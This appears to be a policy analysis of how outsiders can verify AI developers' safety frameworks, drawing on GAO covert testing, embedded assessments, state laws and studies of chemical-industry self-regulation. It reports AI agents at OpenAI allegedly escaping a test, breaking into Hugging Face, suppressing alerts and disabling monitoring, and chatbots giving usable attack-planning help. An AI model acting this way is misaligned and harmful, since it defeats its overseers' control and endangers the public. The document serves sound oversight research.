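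Governments can test a product without the company's permission by using it as an ordinary user would. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits for the US Congress, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that investigators asked two of the platforms for help planning an attack with explosives and two for help planning an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests or took other protective steps, but investigators got usable information from each within 12 hours.

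GAO accepted Anthropic's objection that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the platforms. The results are still useful because the companies had no say in the design of the tests. The companies described their work on safeguards in written replies, but GAO did not say which platform had failed in which way, so outsiders cannot tell whether a reply addresses that company's failures. Covert users can also test only the finished product, so they cannot find out whether a company followed its framework during training.

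### Assessors inside the companies

Embedded assessments are meant to close that gap. The assessors work inside a company, usually in its offices, with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two, both by METR. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong or overconfident (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look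 independent at all*, 2026).

In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the chief executive of Transluce, one of the organisations that OpenAI later chose.

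OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment evaluations, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training. The table compares some of the forum's conditions with what is known of OpenAI's terms.

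| The forum's condition | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Selected models, code, data and documents; no access to the internal messaging system |
| Candid, direct conversations with relevant staff | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone not approved in advance |
| Evaluators keep full editorial control | OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
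| Several organisations with different expertise | Four organisations |
| No other significant commercial business with the company | OpenAI requires disclosure of conflicts and a cooling-off period |

Critics focused on the first two rows. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, added that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of a team. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

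The access is narrower than Altman promised, but it could still produce evidence that outsiders have never had. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting controls, whether demanding tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it inside the company, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee interview only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule is better than it first appears, because if OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

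Goodfire's work is closer to a service for OpenAI. ITPro reports that the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. As OpenAI describes them, none of the four assessments is a general audit of whether the company follows its framework. They should provide more evidence about the company's monitoring than about whether it applied its capability thresholds properly.

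Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a route for taking serious concerns to the board. They acknowledge that this would take staff time, expose trade secrets and create legal risks if assessors found wrongdoing. A company that allows only short visits can prepare for them, much as Volkswagen programmed cars to lower their emissions during tests.

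### What the laws make companies disclose

Laws can require disclosure even from companies that would rather not let outsiders check their work. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and its main requirements apply to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. Companies can show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

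| Law or code | What companies disclose | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework and a report on each new model | The public | Model report by the time of release |
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
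| New York, RAISE Act | Framework; safety incidents | The public; the state | Incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework, including how the company uses third parties to assess risk | The public | Independent compliance audit every year from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Framework, model reports and serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Model report by release; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

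Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder for companies to change their frameworks without much explanation, as xAI and Google DeepMind did in 2025. The law also bars companies from making materially false or misleading statements about how well they comply with their frameworks. It protects some employees who report serious dangers, and their reports may be the law's best source of evidence about what happens inside companies.

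The public will see much less than the state does, because California keeps the incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The definition of a critical incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI would probably have had to report that attack only if its agents had deceived the company to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

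*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the first year of SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence. The law lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies some means of checking their claims. The report still had to advise California on basic choices, such as which companies to cover, how detailed a framework should be and how to sort incident reports. It also recommends that the state strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI. Commenters on the draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), where the approach originated, had already warned that such organisations were immature and struggled to get access. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

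Unlike SB 53, Illinois's law requires an outside audit, so it could produce the first regular, independent evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. How useful this evidence is will depend largely on whether auditors look at substance or only at procedure, and on how much of their work becomes public. An audit would also be easy to pass if the framework's commitments were as loosely worded as many were in 2025.

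Signatories of the European code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with some exceptions, but the code does not define the "appropriate" access these evaluators should get. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but the AI Act is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With these powers, the Commission could check a company's claims in ways that outside researchers cannot. No such fine appears to have become public by early December 2026.

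### Voluntary pledges and the first lawsuit

The federal government has relied on agreement instead. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. NPR reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is more explicit about outside checks than SB 53, but no regulator can fine a company for ignoring it.

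Federal testing has a similar weakness. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test models before release. Such a body could give evaluators standard terms, so that each doesn't have to negotiate its own. But it will have trouble punishing members if they can leave whenever they like.

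California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, is the first major enforcement case. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports claims of public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and does not mention SB 53. The case is still close to a compliance case, because it concerns whether OpenAI's practices matched its public statements. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped a test, after assuring the public that it ran such tests under strict controls and constant oversight. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major developer has identified, and that it has worked openly to understand and address misaligned behaviour. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

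The financial penalties may matter less than the other demands. Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents Bonta alleges as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a court could count far more violations. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it monitors and secures its tests and to give up profits from the practices he objects to.

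The case rests partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites the company's October report that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may decide it is safer to publish less, which would make compliance harder to study. But if the case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal records. Those could show what staff knew before the attack and whether they followed the company's rules, in more detail than any company has yet volunteered.

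## What studies of self-regulation in other industries found

Perfect compliance with AI frameworks would not show that they prevent harm. In a few other industries, researchers have measured whether safety programmes reduce pollution, accidents or injuries. They have studied the chemical industry's programme most closely, and it resembles the AI frameworks in several ways.

### Responsible Care and pollution

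In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the accident damaged the whole industry's reputation. In October 1989, the main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. The pollution code required an "ongoing reduction" in waste but set no minimum, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel members that fell short, but had expelled none by 2000.

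King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using a federal register in which plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered about 3,600 plants and 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

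Members polluted more than similar non-members when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards, by 0.045 points a year on a standardised scale. But companies had chosen whether to join, so a comparison like this mixes two things:

difference between members and non-members = effect of the programme + difference that would have existed anyway

If the companies that joined found pollution harder to cut, they would have improved slowly even without the programme. King and Lenox tried to remove this difference by comparing each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. The estimate was still negative, at −0.070, but not statistically significant. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to +0.01, so any benefit was probably small. However, the estimate depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990.

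Non-members may also have been a poor comparison group because the programme could have affected them too. After 1990, their yearly cuts in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points, while members' cuts grew by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme helped cut non-members' emissions, which would make it look less effective when members are compared with them.

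Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with selection differently, by looking for instrumental variables. These are factors that make a company more likely to join but don't directly affect pollution at the plant under study. An earlier version of their paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the idea with Dow Chemical. Suppose political pressure in New Jersey forces Dow to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the work. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Researchers can use such differences in membership to estimate the programme's effect.

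One study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 estimated that plants owned by members of an industry self-regulation programme released 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

The method fails if pressure on one plant directly affects another. If Dow moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana, for instance, the method would wrongly attribute the resulting pollution to the programme. The estimated effect also changed between versions of the paper. The earlier version found no average change in pollution for a given plant size, and only some of its calculations showed air pollution rising by 7 to 9 per cent. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average, and that conclusion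 is more reliable than the exact size of the effect.

### The same programme and accidents

The results for accidents were much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied accidents at 2,963 plants over the same years. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But using an instrumental variable to correct for selection, they estimated that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a cut of 69 per cent.

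That figure depends on a very large correction, which implies that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 a year without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also tried matching, which compares members' plants with non-members' plants that have similar recorded characteristics. This gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 29 per cent of the rate that members would otherwise have had (0.66 ÷ 2.25). The matching result is easier to believe, although matching cannot correct for unrecorded differences.

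The data contained 304 accidents, but even the larger estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The researchers could not detect an effect on fatal accidents, of which there were about 100.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain why the Responsible Care programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. A company pays for its own accidents through lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and it can prevent some of them simply by getting senior managers to focus on safety. Responsible Care required chief executives to sign safety reports and face their peers at regular meetings. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and a company may gain little by reducing chemicals that the law does not restrict. If this explanation is right, self-regulation works when it prompts companies to do what is already in their interest.

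### Outside certification made no detectable difference

Critics had long complained that Responsible Care had no independent checks. In 1992, a consumer group telephoned 192 members' plants with nine questions about policies the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996. When the group repeated its survey two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

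From 2005, members had to have outside certifiers approve their management systems. Researchers could then compare members' plants with non-members' plants before and after certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no significant effect on emissions at 821 plants.

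These results are disappointing for anyone who hopes that audits will make AI frameworks effective. The certification audits resembled the procedural reviews that Anthropic promised in 2025. They checked management practices, and a company can have well-run procedures without polluting any less. The results do not prove that certification was useless, because a modest effect on rare accidents would be easy to miss. Li and colleagues also found in 2014 that membership itself no longer had a significant effect on accidents between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the early members had already made the main improvements, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

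### Random inspections

Workplace inspections provide stronger evidence about outside checks, although they are government enforcement rather than self-regulation. The main difficulty in measuring their effect is that inspectors often visit a workplace because it has just had an accident. Inspected workplaces therefore look more dangerous than others, and their injury rates tend to fall afterwards even if the inspection achieves nothing, because an unusually bad year is usually followed by a more normal one. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons can be highly inaccurate for this reason.

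David Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, described a similar problem with a voluntary federal programme. Workplaces can join only if their injury rate is below their industry's average, so members are bound to look safer even if the programme doesn't work. Suppose 100 firms start with 5 injuries per 100 workers and adopt the programme's methods, which have no effect. By luck, the rate then falls to 4 at half of the firms and rises to 6 at the other half. Only the firms with the lower rate can join. Members' injury rate is now a third lower than that of the other firms and 20 per cent lower than before they adopted the methods.

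If a lottery decides which workplaces are inspected, the inspected and uninspected workplaces will be alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. Apart from chance, the two groups would not have differed without the inspections. A study that compares members with non-members can only try to estimate how much they would have differed anyway.

California's safety regulator had chosen some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces it had not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 per cent) and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent. The paper found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

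The study counted injuries using workers' compensation claims because inspections can change what a company writes in its own injury log. In the late 1980s, regulators fined a few large plants heavily for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates reported by very large plants more than doubled. AI companies' incident reports could mislead in the same way, since a company that improves its monitoring will find more incidents to report.

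The study was not quite a clinical trial, although Levine compared it to one. The researchers did not have the regulator's list of workplaces that could have been chosen, so they had to find the comparison group themselves. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the study's evidence of cause and effect as moderate.

The same team later studied a federal programme with a true lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that, across 13,251 workplaces, being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 per cent over about four years, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). About a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected, and about a quarter of those not chosen were inspected within three years, so the 3 per cent probably understates the effect of an inspection. In *Improving Regulatory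 Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9 per cent over five years. They also calculated that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where an inspection would help most.

### Required plans and safety cases

AI frameworks are becoming something between a voluntary programme and a regulation, because California now requires large developers to write and follow one. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes this general approach, in which the government requires each company to plan how it will reduce a risk but lets the company choose the means. Coglianese and Lazer use case studies of food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection to show how it can work. They also warn that it is often unclear what counts as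 "good management", which makes the regulator's job harder.

Case studies can show that a company changed its practices after writing a plan, but they cannot isolate the plan's effect on accidents because they do not show how many would have happened without the plan.

Offshore oil also lacks a comparison group. Britain requires operators to produce a safety case for every offshore installation, so there are no similar installations without one. Comparing accidents before and after the rule would not separate its effect from those of new equipment, other regulations and changes in drilling. After BP's 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a national commission recommended that American drillers adopt self-regulation modelled on Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that, at the time, nobody had shown that Responsible Care or any similar programme reduced accidents.

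### Checks, penalties and self-interest

King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes have pressure from governments or campaigners, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for changing the rules. The table shows how far the evidence supports the emphasis on pressure and checks.

| Programme | Who checked | Possible penalty | Result |
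|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, up to 2001 | Companies themselves, and later their peers | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | About 16% more pollution; 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year |
| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Outside certifiers | Loss of membership | No detectable effect of certification |
| California's random inspections | Government inspectors | Fines | 9.4% fewer injuries |
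| Federal random inspections | Government inspectors | Fines | 3% to 9% fewer serious injuries, depending on the measure |
| Nuclear operators' institute | The institute, backed by the regulator | Shutdown by the regulator | Judged highly successful, but with no comparison group |

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. According to King and Lenox, the political scientist Joseph Rees credited it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could pass its findings to the federal regulator and did so twice. In one case, the regulator shut a plant down.

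Checks backed by penalties have the best record in these studies, while certification alone has little support. But the checks differed in more than penalties, because inspectors looked for specific hazards on a factory floor and certifiers approved management systems. Penalties may matter less than what the inspector examines. None of these studies varied one feature while keeping the others the same, so they cannot separate the two effects.

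The law required every large plant to report its emissions, whether or not the plant belonged to Responsible Care. Without those reports, researchers could not have discovered that the program was not reducing pollution. King and Lenox wrote that in many industries such a study would be "almost impossible".

### Whether the results carry over to AI

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger write in a footnote that programmes in concentrated industries are hard to evaluate because nearly all the firms usually join at about the same time. AI is one of those industries, and most of its leading American developers adopted frameworks within two years. Only twelve companies had a framework at the end of 2025, while the chemical studies had thousands of plants to compare.

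Disasters are also too rare for their number to show whether a framework works. If a framework cut a yearly risk of 1 per cent by a quarter, the average number of disasters in ten years would fall from 0.1 to 0.075, which is too small a difference to observe. An effect was hard to measure in the chemical studies even with 100 deadly accidents. Those studies are also weak evidence about disasters on the scale of Bhopal, because a programme that prevents falls and small leaks may do nothing to prevent a rare catastrophe.

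The technology also differs. A chemical plant's emissions may barely change for years until its owner installs new equipment, so researchers can predict fairly well what a similar plant would emit. An AI company may replace its best model within months, and the new model may have dangerous abilities that the old one lacked. Chemical companies also knew how to reduce most of their emissions if they were willing to pay, whereas for some AI risks, such as loss of control, nobody yet knows which safeguards would be enough.

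These are good reasons to distrust any precise figure taken from the older studies, but they concern technology and measurement more than the behaviour of companies. AI companies resemble those in the older studies much more closely in how they behave. Responsible Care also began when an industry feared for its reputation, and it also let companies set their own targets and judge their own progress. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think instead of fixing the problem. AI companies face the same temptation. Competition also pushes them to cut costs, a pressure that nuclear operators did not face because their prices were largely regulated.

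Paul Christiano thought that a very good policy might cut risk by 90 per cent. The largest reduction in any of these older studies is close to that, at 86 per cent, but it covers only process accidents, such as leaks and explosions, and accidents involving violations related to the programme's codes. It also depends on the same kind of correction for selection as the 69 per cent figure. According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, members' plants would have had 6.70 of these accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme, but only 4.31 accidents of all kinds. Those estimates cannot both be right, because the total includes the narrower group. A company that claims such a large benefit for its actual framework should have to provide unusually strong evidence.

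One possible starting estimate is the average of three results: the 16 per cent increase in pollution, no effect, and the 29 per cent reduction in accidents estimated by matching. That average is a reduction of about 4 per cent. Giving half the weight to the accident result and a quarter to each of the others makes the reduction a little over 10 per cent. The exact numbers mean little, because the weights are arbitrary and pollution and accidents are different kinds of harm. Still, it seems reasonable to start by expecting a small benefit, with a serious possibility of none. The 25 per cent cut in risk in the earlier invented example would be optimistic by this standard.

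Where direct evidence about AI exists, it should quickly outweigh an estimate based on other industries. Experiments on jailbreaks are far better evidence of whether a classifier works than any study of chemical plants could be. The older studies are most useful for judging whether a company will spend money on safety when nobody forces it to, because there are so few cases of this in AI.

The best comparison also depends on the danger. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI lost weeks of training and ended up in court, so it had strong reasons to prevent another escape. Such an escape resembles an industrial accident, and Responsible Care seems to have helped with those. If a stranger uses a model to make a weapon, most of the harm falls on people who have no dealings with the developer, as it does with pollution. The developer would still suffer if anyone traced the attack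 to its model, but it might reasonably think that unlikely. The pollution results are therefore the better guide to misuse, and they give little reason to expect much from frameworks that companies write and enforce themselves.

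## What an empirical evaluation of frameworks would need

Researchers who want to evaluate AI safety frameworks have few companies to compare, and the disasters that the frameworks mainly aim to prevent have not happened. They need an outcome other than disasters to measure, and a credible estimate of what companies would have done without a framework.

Little published work explains how to get either. The designs below that have no citation are original suggestions that apply standard statistical methods to frameworks.

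### Why counting catastrophes cannot work

Suppose every company has the same yearly chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, and each year is independent. The chance of seeing none in *n* company-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

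Twelve companies over three years make 36 company-years, so the upper bound on a company's annual chance of causing a catastrophe is about 8 per cent (3 ÷ 36). At that rate, the twelve companies would cause about one catastrophe a year, but would still have a 5 per cent chance of causing none in three years. The real record is shorter, because seven of the twelve first published a framework in 2025.

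People easily read too much into a clean record. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that this success contributed to engineers neglecting warnings. Even if each flight had a 28 per cent chance of disaster, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of nine safe flights in a row (0.72^9 ≈ 0.05).

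Comparing companies that have frameworks with companies that do not takes much more data. The number of company-years needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the yearly risks without and with a framework. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. If a framework cuts the yearly risk from 1 to 0.5 per cent, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.014875 ÷ 0.000025, or about 4,700.

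| Yearly risk with a framework, if it is 1% without | Company-years in each group | Years needed with twelve companies in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,700 | 390 |
| 0.75% | 21,800 | 1,800 |
| 0.9% | 148,000 | 12,300 |

A framework's effect on common events takes far less data to detect. If a company without a framework had ten serious near misses a year and a framework halved that number, about five company-years in each group would be enough. This assumes near misses happen independently, but one fault can cause several, so researchers would need more data.

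### Comparing companies over time

The simplest design compares a company before and after it adopts a framework. This controls for traits of the company that stay the same, such as a cautious founder. It fails if other things change at the same time, as they almost always do in AI. Models gain abilities, attackers learn new methods, and better monitoring turns up incidents nobody would have noticed a year earlier.

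A design called difference-in-differences uses other companies to estimate those changes:

effect = change at companies that adopted − change at companies that did not

Suppose researchers measure how long experts need to defeat a safeguard, and get these invented results:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that adopted a framework | 2 hours | 10 hours | +8 hours |
| Companies that did not | 1 hour | 4 hours | +3 hours |

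The estimated effect is five hours, but in ratios the adopters improved fivefold and the others fourfold, so the framework made safeguards only 25 per cent harder to defeat. The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without frameworks. Because the groups started from different levels, this assumption cannot hold in both hours and ratios, so researchers have to choose the scale before they see the results.

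Self-selection is a bigger problem, as it was in the chemical studies. The companies that adopted frameworks may be the ones most worried about misuse, which would have improved faster anyway, so the comparison would overstate the frameworks' effect. Copying would lead it to understate the effect. If the non-adopters in the example reached four hours only by imitating the adopters' classifiers, and would otherwise have reached two, the true effect is seven hours instead of five.

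There have been very few opportunities for this kind of comparison. Amazon, Meta and xAI published frameworks in early 2025, but they had promised in May 2024 to write them, four days after Google DeepMind published its first. The only clean comparison is of Anthropic and OpenAI with all other companies, over at most eight months. If researchers compared those two with four others, the six companies would form 15 possible pairs of adopters. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI had improved more than all four others, the chance of that happening by luck would be 1 in 15, or about 7 per cent, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

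Now that most leading American developers have a framework, researchers could compare strong frameworks with weak ones. They could measure strength using the marks in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, although those marks cover only the frameworks' text.

### Comparing companies on either side of a legal line

A law that applies only above a cut-off creates a different opportunity for evaluation. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes two cut-offs in SB 53. The law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties, such as publishing a framework, apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

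A company that earned $490 million probably resembles one that earned $510 million in most ways. If safety practices were sharply better just above the revenue line, the extra duties that apply there would be the likely reason. The law also requires developers on both sides of the line to report critical safety incidents, so researchers would have the same outcome measure for both groups.

Very few companies have revenue near the threshold. A developer whose revenue triples every year can go from $200 million one year to $600 million the next without having a year near it. The companies that matter most are far above the threshold, so we can't learn anything about them by comparing companies just above and just below it. Some smaller developers also already have voluntary frameworks, which would hide part of the effect.

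According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose and simply requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The comparison would therefore estimate the effect of requiring companies to publish a framework, whatever its quality. Only the state could make this comparison with full data, because the incident reports are confidential.

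### Audits by lottery

A lottery solves the problem of self-selection, as it did in the workplace inspection trials. When Illinois's yearly compliance audits begin in 2028, a regulator there could choose each company's audit month by lottery. Researchers would then compare companies that had just been audited with those still waiting.

California is building up a supply of AI auditors through two new laws. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that SB 813 sets up a system of independent assessment and AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the state must certify organisations to do the assessments by January 2028.

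Randomizing the timing of audits would identify the effect of an audit, which is only part of the effect of a framework. It would also miss any improvements companies made as soon as they knew audits were coming. A dozen companies would also be too small a sample, since even the 13,000 workplaces in the federal inspection study were not quite enough.

Auditors could get a larger sample by randomizing within companies, for example by choosing at random which training runs to examine. A large developer may have hundreds of runs a year. The drawback is that managers who learn from one audit may fix the same problem everywhere, so the unexamined comparison runs would improve too.

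Cost limits all of these designs. The Next Web reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in credits for running AI models, which OpenAI provided free. At that rate, four inquiries a year at each of twelve companies would use about $19 million in credits, not counting staff pay. If the companies supply the credits, they gain some influence over the people checking them.

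### Planting a problem to see who finds it

An auditor could secretly give a company's staff a problem with a known answer. The auditor could, for instance, train a model to have a harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability and to hide it during ordinary tests, then include that model among those the staff evaluate. Another option is to add records of forbidden actions to the activity that monitors review. A few senior managers would have to know about the test so that nobody cancelled a product because of a planted problem.

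Planting problems would measure the probability of detection directly. Evaluators could also record whether managers who received the planted result ordered the safeguard that their framework requires. Alaga and colleagues propose a related method called stress testing, in which a company imagines how its framework could fail, checks it against a list of worst cases, or invites outsiders to challenge its assumptions. Planted problems would test the staff's work as well as the framework itself.

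The number of planted problems needed is manageable. If staff found 18 of 20, the estimated detection rate would be 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 68 to 99 per cent. If they found all 20, they might still miss up to 14 per cent of such problems. Showing that they miss fewer than 1 per cent would take about 300 planted problems with no misses (3 ÷ 300 = 1 per cent).

Auditors can plant only the problems they can imagine, and a real dangerous ability may be harder to spot. Staff may also learn to recognise the planted problems. And the test measures only how well the company's process works, whatever the reason, so finding the framework's contribution would still require comparison with a similar company that has no framework.

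### Calculating risk from expert estimates

Researchers can also estimate an effect they cannot observe. Murray and others published a method for this in 2025, which Ziosi and colleagues describe. Researchers choose typical scenarios, break each one into a sequence of events, and estimate how often the scenario would happen without AI. They then use test results to estimate how much AI changes each event, and combine the estimates. Another team applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nuclear engineers have long done similar calculations, working backwards from an accident to its causes and forwards from a fault to its consequences.

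Ziosi and colleagues give ransomware as one example, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. AI can help them collect email addresses, write malicious software and compose convincing messages. The table adds invented numbers for 100 criminal groups, with a loss of $200,000 for each successful attack.

| Situation | Attacks per group each year | Share that succeed | Expected yearly loss |
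|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 2% | $20 million |
| AI, company has no framework | 80 | 3% | $48 million |
| AI, company has a framework | 60 | 2.5% | $30 million |

AI adds $28 million in losses, and the framework prevents $18 million of that, or 64 per cent. The second row has to include the precautions the company would have taken anyway. If the researchers omit them, they will overestimate how much the framework reduces losses.

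A calculation like this can show which step matters most, but its answer is only as accurate as the estimates. Errors in the estimates multiply, so if all four inputs are double their true values, the calculated loss is 16 times too high. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single risk score can hide this uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

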